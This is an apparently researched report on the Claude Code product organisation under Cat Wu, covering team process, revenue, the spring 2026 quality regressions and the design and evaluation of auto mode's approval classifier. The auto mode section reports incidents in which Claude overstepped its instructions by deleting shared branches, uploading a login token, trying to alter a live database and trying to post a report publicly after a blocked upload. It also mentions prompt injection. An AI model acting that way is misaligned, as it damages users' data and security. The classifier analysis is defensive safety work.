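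The team could not always predict what would become unnecessary. Plan mode tells Claude to propose a plan before it writes any code, and Cherny said the harness did this by adding a single sentence to the request. In October he expected to remove plan mode eventually. In February he suggested to Lightcone that people might stop needing it within a month, but he told Lenny's Newsletter the same month that he started 80 percent of his tasks in it.

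Removing a feature also annoys the people who use it, so Cherny's rule was that the team should replace it with something that served the same purpose better. Users could once make Claude reason for longer by typing certain words. After adding a simple switch for this, the team dropped most of the words but kept "ultrathink", which appeared on screen in rainbow colours, for sentimental reasons.

### From coding to Cowork

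People were meanwhile using the terminal program for work unrelated to software. In May 2025 Cherny found a data scientist at the office using it to analyse data, who had worked out how to install it without help. Users outside the company used it to monitor tomato plants, analyse a genome and recover wedding photos from a damaged hard drive. Cherny took this as evidence of what he called latent demand, meaning that if people put up with an awkward tool to do something its makers never intended, they will probably want a product designed for that purpose.

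The terminal was awkward for them. An Anthropic marketing employee tried Claude Code because she was writing about it, and had to deal with about 30 permission prompts.

Wu had noticed the same demand by October. She used Claude Code for market research, and told Every about a project to rank the world's companies by how many engineers they had. In September, Anthropic had renamed the Claude Code SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same harness, the Claude Agent SDK. She said the name changed because many thousands of companies were already using the kit, often for purposes other than coding, such as health, financial and legal assistants. She thought an agent that could run for a long time, reach the internet, and write and run code could do almost anything.

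Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026. Cherny said his team had built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*), and he told Lenny's Newsletter that it took ten days. After someone suggested putting Claude Code inside the desktop app, the team did so and added a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent's work from the rest of the user's system. Claude Code wrote all the code for it.

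The short schedule is impressive, but the team was building on Anthropic's existing desktop app and on an agent and tools that had been in daily use for more than a year. The ten days produced a research preview that Cherny himself called rough. Anthropic soon had to add protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files. Like Claude Code, Cowork was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document. Its users were less likely than programmers to recognise such an attack.

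At the end of January, Anthropic added plugins to Cowork. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* described them as a way to turn Claude into a specialist for a particular role or company, and the first eleven included plugins for sales, legal and finance teams. Cherny said Cowork was a hit immediately, whereas Claude Code had taken months to catch on.

Wu's part in building Cowork is unclear, and these accounts don't show that it was her idea. Cherny credited "Felix, Sam, Jenny, and the team". In the same interview he said that Wu did more of the coordination, planning and forecasting while he wrote more code. That would fit a role in the launch, but he didn't connect the remark with Cowork. Wu had recognised the demand at least three months before the product appeared, and by April 2026 she was its head of product.

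### Revenue and users

Anthropic gave its fullest figures for Claude Code when it raised $30 billion in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported them on February 12. They are run-rate figures, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, so the $2.5 billion for Claude Code was its annual pace of revenue, not the amount it had already earned.

Most figures for earlier dates cover Anthropic as a whole. The Information's *Sources*, which also reported the Anysphere hires, gave the company's revenue pace in July 2025. Anthropic later gave a figure for the end of that year in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*.

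| Date | Anthropic's total run-rate revenue | Claude Code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | $4 billion | No figure | The Information |
| October 2025 | No figure | 70 to 80 percent of Anthropic's technical staff used it daily | Wu, to Every |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | About $1.25 billion at most | Asianet Newsable for the total; Claude Code calculated from the February figures |
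| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | More than $2.5 billion; weekly users double the January 1 number | Axios |

The calculation for the end of 2025 relies on Anthropic's statement that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since the start of 2026. Weekly users had also doubled, so Anthropic was earning about as much from each user as before, or slightly more.

Anthropic also said in its funding announcement that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year and that companies now supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue. It did not give the number of weekly users, so outsiders could not tell how large that number was before or after it doubled.

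Anthropic cited an outside analysis that attributed 4 percent of all public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub to Claude Code, twice the share of a month earlier. The analysis came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to Lenny's Newsletter. It could not cover private projects, where most companies keep their code, and it counted trivial changes along with important ones. Nolan reported that major engineering teams at Microsoft had widely adopted Claude Code, even though Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot.

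Demand for Claude Code had at times exceeded what Anthropic could supply. VentureBeat reported that the company tightened usage limits after the tool proved unexpectedly popular in July 2025, when some subscribers ran it overnight.

### How much the models explain

Cherny told Lenny's Newsletter that growth had steepened with new models, first with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and again in November. He said Claude Code wrote perhaps 20 percent of his own code at the February 2025 launch, 30 percent in May, and all of it from November. He told Y Combinator the launch figure was 10 percent, so the early figures are imprecise, but the later jump is far larger than that discrepancy. Willison (2026), who did not work for Anthropic, also listed a "November inflection point" first in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*.

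In February Cherny estimated that the software around a model might improve its performance by 10 or 20 percent, and said that the next model then wipes out the gain. On that estimate, Wu's product decisions would account for little of what Claude Code could do. But four months earlier he had told Every that plan mode, which is part of that software, could double or triple Claude's success rate, and he had no measurements for either claim.

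Both explanations fit the revenue figures. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose by about 55 percent in the first six weeks of 2026, while Claude Code's more than doubled, so Claude Code supplied at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of the $5 billion increase. If better models had lifted all of Anthropic's products equally, Claude Code would have grown only as fast as the rest. Its extra growth could have come from the new web and desktop versions, from selling harder to large companies, or from models that had improved more at coding than at anything else.

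Competition with Cursor is a better reason to credit the product. Cursor's customers could also use Anthropic's models, so developers who wanted only the better model didn't need to switch to Claude Code. Those who chose it anyway must have preferred something else about it, such as the harness or the price, and Wu was involved in both.

Shipper, who often tested Claude models before their release, told Wu and Cherny that he could easily tell whether a new model was better in Claude Code but found it hard to tell in the chat app. He attributed this to how much the harness affects the model's performance. If other users had the same experience, a better model brought Anthropic more customers because of Claude Code, and the growth can't be divided neatly between the model and Claude Code.

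## The first half of 2026: how Wu's team decided what to build and ship

By early 2026, Wu's team could build far more features than it could sensibly release. Wu wrote that a product manager could now turn an idea into a working prototype in an afternoon, so the harder job was choosing which prototypes to keep. "Product management on the AI exponential", an essay by Wu that Anthropic published on March 19, explains how her team chose. She discussed the subject again in an April podcast with Lenny Rachitsky, who runs Lenny's Newsletter, in two press interviews in May, and in her July conversation with Willison.

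The essay's original web address now shows an article by Yan about another Anthropic product, and readers could easily mistake the article for Wu's. *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #100*, by the Korean blogger panicdev (2026), quotes several passages of Wu's essay in English.

### From prototype to release

Wu wrote that her team had largely replaced "documentation-first thinking" with "prototype-first thinking". She told Willison that two years earlier, a product manager would typically have spent six months talking to customers and agreeing on a detailed specification with other departments before anyone wrote code. Her team started with working prototypes instead. Engineers, designers and product managers all built them and showed them to each other in demo sessions, which replaced stand-up meetings.

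If someone did write a specification, Wu advised giving it to Claude Code to see whether it could build the feature. Her example was a colleague named Noah, who did this with his specification for plugins and got back a prototype close to production quality. The team based the released version on it. Other features began as what she called side quests, short experiments outside any official plan. These included the desktop version, the to-do list and a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question.

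Yan worked similarly on her own product. She could build a working agent on an unfinished interface in an afternoon. Her team redesigned the interface several times after finding problems that weeks of document review would have missed.

The team then gave the prototype to Anthropic's employees and to some early customers who would criticise it frankly. Wu told Willison that before Anthropic released a feature to the public, it had to reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention, meaning that enough people kept using it. Suppose 200 employees try a new feature in its first week and only 15 still use it a month later. Many of the 200 may only have been curious, and the drop suggests that the feature doesn't solve a problem they have often. Wu said that every engineer knew the thresholds, and that they also made features more polished because people abandon things that work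 badly. She didn't give the figures, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the thresholds were.

Once a feature was ready, the team usually released it as a research preview. Wu told Rachitsky that the team used the label to tell users the feature was an early idea that Anthropic might not support forever. This committed the team to less, so it could release something within a week or two. According to StationLM's transcript, an engineer would post the finished feature in an internal "evergreen launch room". The people in charge of documentation, product marketing and developer relations then took over, and could have an announcement ready the next day.

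The team still wrote full requirements documents for projects that needed months of infrastructure work. For a feature with an unclear purpose, someone might write a page on its goals, its best uses and the failures the team had to fix. Wu sometimes wrote roughly five evals for such a feature herself, noted which ones Claude passed, and shared the prompt she had used to raise the success rate. She thought even ten good evals could show a team what it was aiming for and how far it had to go.

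Wu also wanted engineers to make decisions without waiting for her. The whole team reviewed its metrics every week and kept a written list of principles covering who its main users were and what it was willing to trade away. Many engineers could read a complaint on X and release a feature in response by the end of the week, with almost no involvement from a product manager. Wu deserves a good deal of credit for the process that allowed this, though little direct credit for the features themselves.

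Wu's team tried features with employees before release, so the product management blog Elezea was only half right to place her on the "shipping is the test" side of a debate about whether teams need to validate an idea before they release it. The trial's obvious weakness was that Anthropic's employees are unusually technical and unusually interested in Claude. Wu also said they could use a lot of tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for), although some did run into limits. A feature could therefore be popular inside the company even if it used up a paying subscriber's weekly allowance in a day.

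### A feature Wu did not understand

Wu did not at first see the appeal of remote control, a feature that lets a user steer a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone or web browser. She never needed it because, when she was away from her desk, she started tasks in the phone app and they ran on Anthropic's computers. She thought other people should simply set up a remote environment too.

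A remote environment has to contain everything the task needs. A developer at the online shop might have a test copy of the customer database on her laptop, and half-finished changes she hasn't uploaded. Claude can use both if it runs on the laptop, but to use the cloud version, she would first have to copy or recreate them in the remote environment.

Many members of Wu's team loved remote control, and after the rollout many people described the same evening routine to her. They plugged in their laptops, opened several remote control sessions, locked the screen and directed Claude from the couch. Wu told Willison that she now understood the appeal and that the team was building on this way of working.

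Her account is a good example of a manager changing her mind because of usage. If her team had needed her approval for a specification, she might well have rejected the idea. She probably misjudged it because, as she said, her own coding tasks were very easy and didn't depend on anything on her computer. However, she gave no usage figures and didn't say whether employees or the public changed her mind.

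### Planning around the next model

Prototypes also suited Wu's argument about planning. According to Hiller, she wrote that what is technically possible at the start of a project no longer predicts what will be possible at the end. A team that designs around a weakness in the current model may finish just as a new model fixes it.

Wu supported this with figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Hiller and *Why Traditional PM Assumptions Are Dead*, from BestHub, both report that she compared Claude Sonnet 3.5, which could handle software tasks that take a person 21 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which could handle tasks that take nearly 12 hours. Both call this a 41-fold increase in 16 months, but 12 hours is about 34 times 21 minutes. A 41-fold increase would be about 14 hours and 20 minutes, so the multiple may come from a different estimate for Opus 4.6.

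The measurement also means something narrower than "can complete". According to a review of METR's original study on the programming blog emptysqua.re, METR timed people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and calculated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour result therefore means the model would fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. People in that study had to stop after eight hours, so if METR kept that limit, the figure for Opus 4.6 is longer than any task it timed directly.

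Wu's argument doesn't depend on the exact multiple. A 34-fold increase in 16 months is a doubling in task length about every three months. At that rate, the model available at the end of a six-month project could handle tasks nearly four times as long as those the first model could handle. The trend in the original study was slower, with a doubling about every seven months, but that is still an increase of about 80 percent over six months. Either change could make part of a careful plan obsolete, although a team can't tell from success on METR's tasks which weakness will disappear.

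The to-do list was her main example. When early users asked Claude Code to make large changes, such as editing a function call in 20 places, it would change five and stop. Sid, one of the original engineers, reasoned that a person would write a list, so he gave Claude a tool for keeping one. Claude then failed to tick off finished items, so the team made the harness insert a reminder every few messages. Wu wrote that this worked, "but it was a hack". The next model kept its list up to date without help, so the team deleted the reminders.

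Wu told Rachitsky that Opus 4 and later models used the list without being pushed to. BestHub dated the change to Opus 4.6, apparently by combining it with the essay's separate statement that the team had cut the system prompt by 20 percent for that model. By April, Wu considered the list optional for Claude, though users could still follow Claude's progress on it. The reminders took little work to add or remove, so they were a reasonable use of the team's time even though they didn't last.

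New models also made it worth retrying ideas that had failed. The team had tried several times to build an automatic code reviewer and had released simpler versions, but Claude missed too many bugs for engineers to rely on it. Later models could run several reviewing agents at once, follow a change through the whole codebase and produce a list of real problems. After that, Anthropic's engineers waited for the reviewer's approval before they merged code. Wu recommended keeping such prototypes so that a team can try each new model in them and see at once whether the idea now works.

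She also warned against planning too far ahead. With a powerful enough model, she said, a product might need only a text box, and anyone can design that. The difficult part is getting the most out of the current model while its weaknesses still matter. One of her methods was to ask Claude why it had made a mistake. It might answer that it had misread an instruction, or had given the testing to a subagent and never checked the result. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always accurate, so its answers are best treated as ideas to test. At team lunches, Wu also asked each of her colleagues for their impression of a new model, then checked the usage data for evidence of it.

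In May she applied this thinking to the whole product. In Ars Technica's *Claude Code's product lead talks usage limits, transparency, and the "lean harness"* (2026), she laughed and said, "we have no grand plan!" She named Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a guiding principle. Sutton argued that general methods that benefit from more computing power tend to beat systems built on specialised human knowledge. She could imagine the terminal, desktop and other versions merging back into one text box.

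thehuman2ai's *TechCrunch* (2026) summarises the other press interview, which TechCrunch published on May 13. Wu expected the next step to be AI that offers help before anyone asks, and NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them* reported her view that such systems would learn users' routines and automate tasks for them. Buteau, who collected her remarks, also quotes her as saying that a company that thinks about competitors ends up "perpetually two weeks, or like, a month behind". Her product's history is less tidy. Anthropic had released Claude Code on the web after OpenAI and Google offered similar products, so following a competitor was sometimes the right decision.

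### From six months to a day

Wu told Rachitsky that the time many features took had fallen from six months to one month, and sometimes to a week or a day. Rachitsky mentioned a calendar someone had made of Anthropic's launches, which showed a major feature or product every day. The best-known example of this speed is Cowork, which the team built on top of the existing agent in about ten days.

The six-month schedule that Wu used for comparison is a fair starting point for the software industry but a poor one for Claude Code, because her team had probably never worked that slowly. Cherny built the original demo in two days, and Anthropic released the product to the public about five months after he joined the company. Some features took much longer than a week. Employees began using auto mode, which checks actions automatically, in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't release it to the public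 until March 24.

Employees also had access to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only as a limited preview. Rachitsky asked whether it explained the team's speed. Wu said it had helped a little, but the team had been moving fast for several quarters and most of the increase came from little process and high expectations. Wolff, in *Engineering at AI Speed*, gave the tools more credit and argued that once writing code costs almost nothing, the only competitive advantage is how quickly a team learns. Neither offered a measurement that separates the effect of the models from that of the process.

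Wu acknowledged some of the drawbacks. The team sometimes released two overlapping features because employees liked both and it wanted the public to choose. New users then couldn't tell which to use. Other people felt they had to check X every day to keep up. Wu had opposed a tutorial because she thought the product should be easy to understand without one. But so many users asked which ten of its hundred features they needed that the team added a guide, `/powerup`.

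She also admitted that some releases were less polished than she wished. A buggy launch would once have kept her awake, but now she accepted it if the bug didn't block the product's main use, because the team would hear about it and fix it in the next release. This is hard to reconcile with her later statement that the retention bar kept unpolished features from reaching the public.

Within weeks of the March essay, Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code. Wu said that an employee working with Claude had prepared a change to how Anthropic packages its releases, and that two rounds of human review had missed the mistake. She called it a process failure and said that the employee still worked at Anthropic and that most of the new safeguards were already in place.

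### The quality problems of March and April

From early March, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic investigated for weeks and published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on April 23, the day Rachitsky's interview with Wu came out. Anthropic blamed three separate changes, which had affected Claude Code, Cowork and the kit for building other agents. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, the paid connection for outside software.

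| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, since long reasoning could make the program look frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed after an hour's pause | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug kept removing reasoning for the rest of the session |
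| New length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers from the new Opus 4.7 | Worse coding; a 3 percent drop on one eval |

The reasoning setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. More thinking usually gives better results, but it is slower and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. The company announced the change inside the product, and users could reverse it with a command. When users complained, the team first made the setting easier to find. Most people still left it on medium, and on April 7 Anthropic restored the higher default.

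The bug was more complicated. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so Anthropic keeps a processed copy for a while to avoid repeating the work. After a long pause that copy is gone, and the next request costs more. Anthropic therefore decided to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. The bug repeated the deletion at every turn after that. Suppose Claude had found that another part of the online shop depended on a function's odd way of rounding prices, and so had left the function alone. With that reasoning deleted, it might "correct" the rounding later in the session. The repeated deletions also kept the processed copy from being useful, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

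The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The team had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no problem. It found the 3 percent drop only later, by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evals.

At least one of these changes was in effect for about 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20, though not every user experienced every problem. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted towards editing code without researching it first, and that it reasoned less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded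 in real problems" and that the harness caused them, not the models.

The problems were therefore in the part of Claude Code that Wu's product organisation was responsible for. Anthropic named nobody, and there is no evidence that she personally approved any of the three changes. But if she gets some credit as head of product when the harness works well, she also shares responsibility for these problems.

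Haste alone doesn't explain what happened, because Anthropic tested the length limits for weeks, and the bug got past several human and automated reviews as well as employees' daily use. The tests didn't cover the conditions where the problems appeared. Many employees used internal builds that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people trying to reproduce it. The retention bar wouldn't have helped much either. It measures whether people like a new feature enough to keep using it, but nobody chooses to adopt a hidden change to a default or to the system prompt.

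The episode casts more doubt on Wu's argument that the team could fix mistakes in the next release. The length limits lasted four days, which fits her description. But the lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, even though users started complaining soon after it appeared. The bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. Fast releases help when a team can recognise the problem, but here several changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic said it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

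Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23 and promised to change its process. More employees would use the exact public build, and Anthropic would run a broad set of evals for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

### Subscriptions and outside tools

Some users were also angry about what their subscriptions covered. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price to use Claude up to certain limits, while a developer who uses the API pays for every token. People had found they could connect a subscription to agents from outside Anthropic, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and get the cheaper subscription rate there too.

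Anthropic stopped this in the spring of 2026. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, a subscriber described the email announcing the change. Anthropic cited limited capacity, said it was prioritizing its core products and offered a one-time credit. The writer's use of OpenClaw would now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month. Rachitsky put the price of a subscription at about $200 a month.

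Rachitsky told Wu that people were upset and confused and that the decision seemed to harm the open-source community. Wu replied that demand was very high, that Anthropic was adding capacity and making Claude Code use fewer tokens, and that the subscriptions weren't designed for the usage patterns of outside products. She said Anthropic had to put its own products and the API first, and she was glad that subscribers had received some credit to ease the change. When Rachitsky asked whether the decision served Anthropic's mission, Wu said that the company wanted to reach more users and that subscriptions to its own products were one way to do so, though this sometimes came "at the expense of third-party products".

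Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Ars Technica reported that Dario Amodei said at the May conference that the company had planned for growth of ten times a year and had seen 80 times. Subscribers who stayed with Claude Code were also running out of their usage allowances. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*, Anthropic's Lydia Hallie blamed tighter limits at busy hours and very long conversations. She advised people to use Sonnet 4.6, because Opus used up an allowance about twice as fast. She did not mention the reasoning bug, which Anthropic added as a likely cause in its April 23 account. In May the company announced a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX and doubled Claude Code's usage limits on its Pro and Max plans.

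More capacity didn't end the dispute. In July, Junaid (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* that a user who connected a Claude subscription to an outside coding agent still saw a notice that Anthropic would charge by the token. He preferred the interface of OpenCode, a competing agent, but couldn't use his subscription there. He also complained that Claude Code had about 9,100 open reports on GitHub, including one, more than a year old, about a screen flicker. That total is a poor measure of bugs because, according to Wu, people also used GitHub to request every feature imaginable.

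Junaid's complaint weakens the argument that developers chose Claude Code over Cursor, which offered the same Claude models, because it was a better product. Once the subscription discount applied only to Anthropic's own tools, some of them may have stayed with Claude Code because it cost less.

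## January to October 2026: from approving every action to automatic approval

When Wu announced her departure in November, she recalled that users of the early Claude Code prototype had to approve most actions by hand, according to 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). She said they mainly asked Claude questions or had it write tests. By the time she left, Claude could carry out large code migrations and build new products.

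A large migration can take thousands of actions, too many for a person to approve one by one. Since 2025 users had been able to let Claude edit files without asking, but they still had to approve most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which used a second AI model to decide whether to approve them. By Wu's last day, auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

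### Approving without reading

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. Wu read every one in the early days, but few people seem to have kept doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published on August 7, 2026, gave the figure as 97 percent. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent in about five months.

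Most prompts are for harmless commands such as running tests, which even a careful reader would approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic noted that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. That comparison is suggestive at best, because people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Many users took steps to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active terminal users had written a rule that approved some Bash commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. About 62 percent had either used the setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

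The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option turns off permission prompts, and Anthropic advised against using it outside an isolated environment, or sandbox. A sandbox was the safer way to avoid prompts, but users had to configure it for each new thing Claude needed to do, and it worked poorly for tasks that needed the internet. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* described the choice between approving every action and checking nothing as awkward.

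In March, Anthropic described several incidents from its internal incident log. Claude had deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. No attacker was involved. Claude had gone further than the user intended while trying to help, so a check that looked only for malicious behaviour would have missed these cases.

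### What the user sees

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks Claude to find out why the checkout page is slow and fix it, and then goes to lunch. Claude reads the code and edits a file in the project folder, and these actions go ahead immediately. Claude then asks to run the tests. The harness passes the command to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier because it sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. The classifier allows the command, and the tests run without a permission prompt.

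Next, Claude concludes that old records are slowing the page down and asks to run a command that would delete them from the live order database. The developer asked for a faster page but never mentioned deleting anything, and the deletion would be permanent, so the classifier blocks the command. The harness sends Claude the reason for the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Claude might then try a different fix on a test copy of the database, or ask the developer whether it can delete the old records.

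If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

A real case at Anthropic was similar. Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive. It then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked that and asked the employee what to do.

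The classifier takes the user's words into account, which a fixed list of approved commands can't do. Shihipar, who appeared with Wu in the July conversation, told Willison that auto mode lets Claude upload code to GitHub if the user has asked for it and blocks the upload if the user has written "don't push". Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations of its actions from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A separate check scans the web pages, files and command results that Claude is about to read, and adds a warning to anything that looks like a hidden instruction.

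Running a second model takes time and money, so that model works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. The standard rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, including leaking data, switching off security logs and skipping a company's required review before new code goes live. Companies can add their own rules. By August, auto mode was also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending passwords outside the company. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

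In its March tests, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. The misses amounted to only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Wrong blocks make auto mode less convenient, but Claude usually needs only one extra attempt, by another route, whereas an unnecessary permission prompt can hold up a job for as long as the developer is away.

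Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action.

### From employees to most subscribers

Anthropic's employees started using auto mode in January 2026. Wu said her team worked with the company's alignment and safeguards teams to introduce it internally and strengthen it before its public release. On March 24, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview for customers on the Team plan, with other business customers to follow within days. Users had to enable it themselves, and Anthropic still recommended running it in an isolated environment. By July 10, auto mode was available to every Claude Code user.

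Early that month, Willison asked how people at Anthropic ran Claude Code safely. He admitted that he mostly ran it with the checks off and felt "incredibly guilty about it", though he had begun switching away from this about three weeks earlier. Wu answered, "Why not auto mode?" and said almost everyone at Anthropic used it. She thought the team could probably remove the special file-editing tool, at least for people in auto mode, who no longer approved each change.

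On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), and defaults that companies had set for their staff didn't change. Anthropic also stopped counting the classifier's work against subscribers' usage limits. Large companies on the Enterprise plan and developers paying by the token still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

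On October 22, Anthropic announced a wider rollout of auto mode, which would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, the *Permission modes* page of Claude Code's documentation listed it as the starting setting on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions. Users could still return to manual approval by pressing Shift+Tab. The page warned that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

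Making auto mode the default in August mattered more than releasing it in March. The first users had chosen auto mode, and many had probably been skipping checks before, so the mode made them safer. The default also applied to people who never compared the options, including some who had been reading the approval prompts.

Anthropic's customers gave mostly practical reasons for using auto mode. One engineer, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests when it finished at 5 a.m. Martin Emde of the payroll software company Gusto, who uses auto mode every day, had started 2,425 sessions since December, but auto mode can't have handled all of them because the count begins more than three months before its public release. Anthropic also reported that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests.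 That figure doesn't show how much auto mode added, because keen users may have been both more productive and quicker to adopt it.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic published its main safety evidence with the August 7 announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then counted how many testers refused, and how many of the same commands auto mode blocked.

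The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. They would also have added little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Using both together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode alone.

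The study also supports the idea that people get tired. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts, so they account for more of the later results. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same throughout.

All this is good evidence that people who see a long run of harmless prompts will usually approve a dangerous one, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects. The testers had no customer database to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they didn't know the code well enough to notice a command aimed at the wrong folder. A developer at the online shop would recognise the name of the live order database. Knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful, or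 it might have reassured them that nothing in the exercise could do real harm. The study can't show which effect was larger.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. The 143 who refused might be careful people who would have refused nearly every time, or they might have happened to be paying attention at that moment. If the first explanation is right, manual approval works well for a minority of users, and the average of 13.6 percent is a poor guide to their behavior. Showing each person several dangerous commands would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

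The 89 percent figure also has to be read alongside the rate of wrong blocks, because a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent on this test and be useless. Anthropic's March tests had found few wrong blocks, but those tests used actions from its own employees and an earlier version of auto mode. The August article gave no new rate for wrong blocks. It reported that about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, which Anthropic took as a sign that auto mode was doing useful work. That is hard to judge without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

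### Harm in real sessions

The testers' work was artificial, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much harm an action did and one for how clearly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

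Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 percent. The gap appeared at every level of harm that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic looked only at sessions that had already raised suspicion, so these percentages don't mean that one in 16 manually approved sessions ends in serious harm. Comparing how common harm is in each mode also requires the share of sessions that the safety systems flagged in each, which Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Anthropic's percentages would then give about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better.

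Users still chose whether to use auto mode in May and June, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Those who chose it may have been more experienced or may have given Claude different work. Someone about to make a risky change to a live system might well have switched to manual approval for that session, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random. Unlike the tester study, the session figures come from real work, and they show a difference in the same direction, but they can't establish that auto mode caused it.

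### Deliberate attacks

Prompt injection differs from an overeager agent because an attacker can keep looking for something that works. Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test for prompt injection and other failures.

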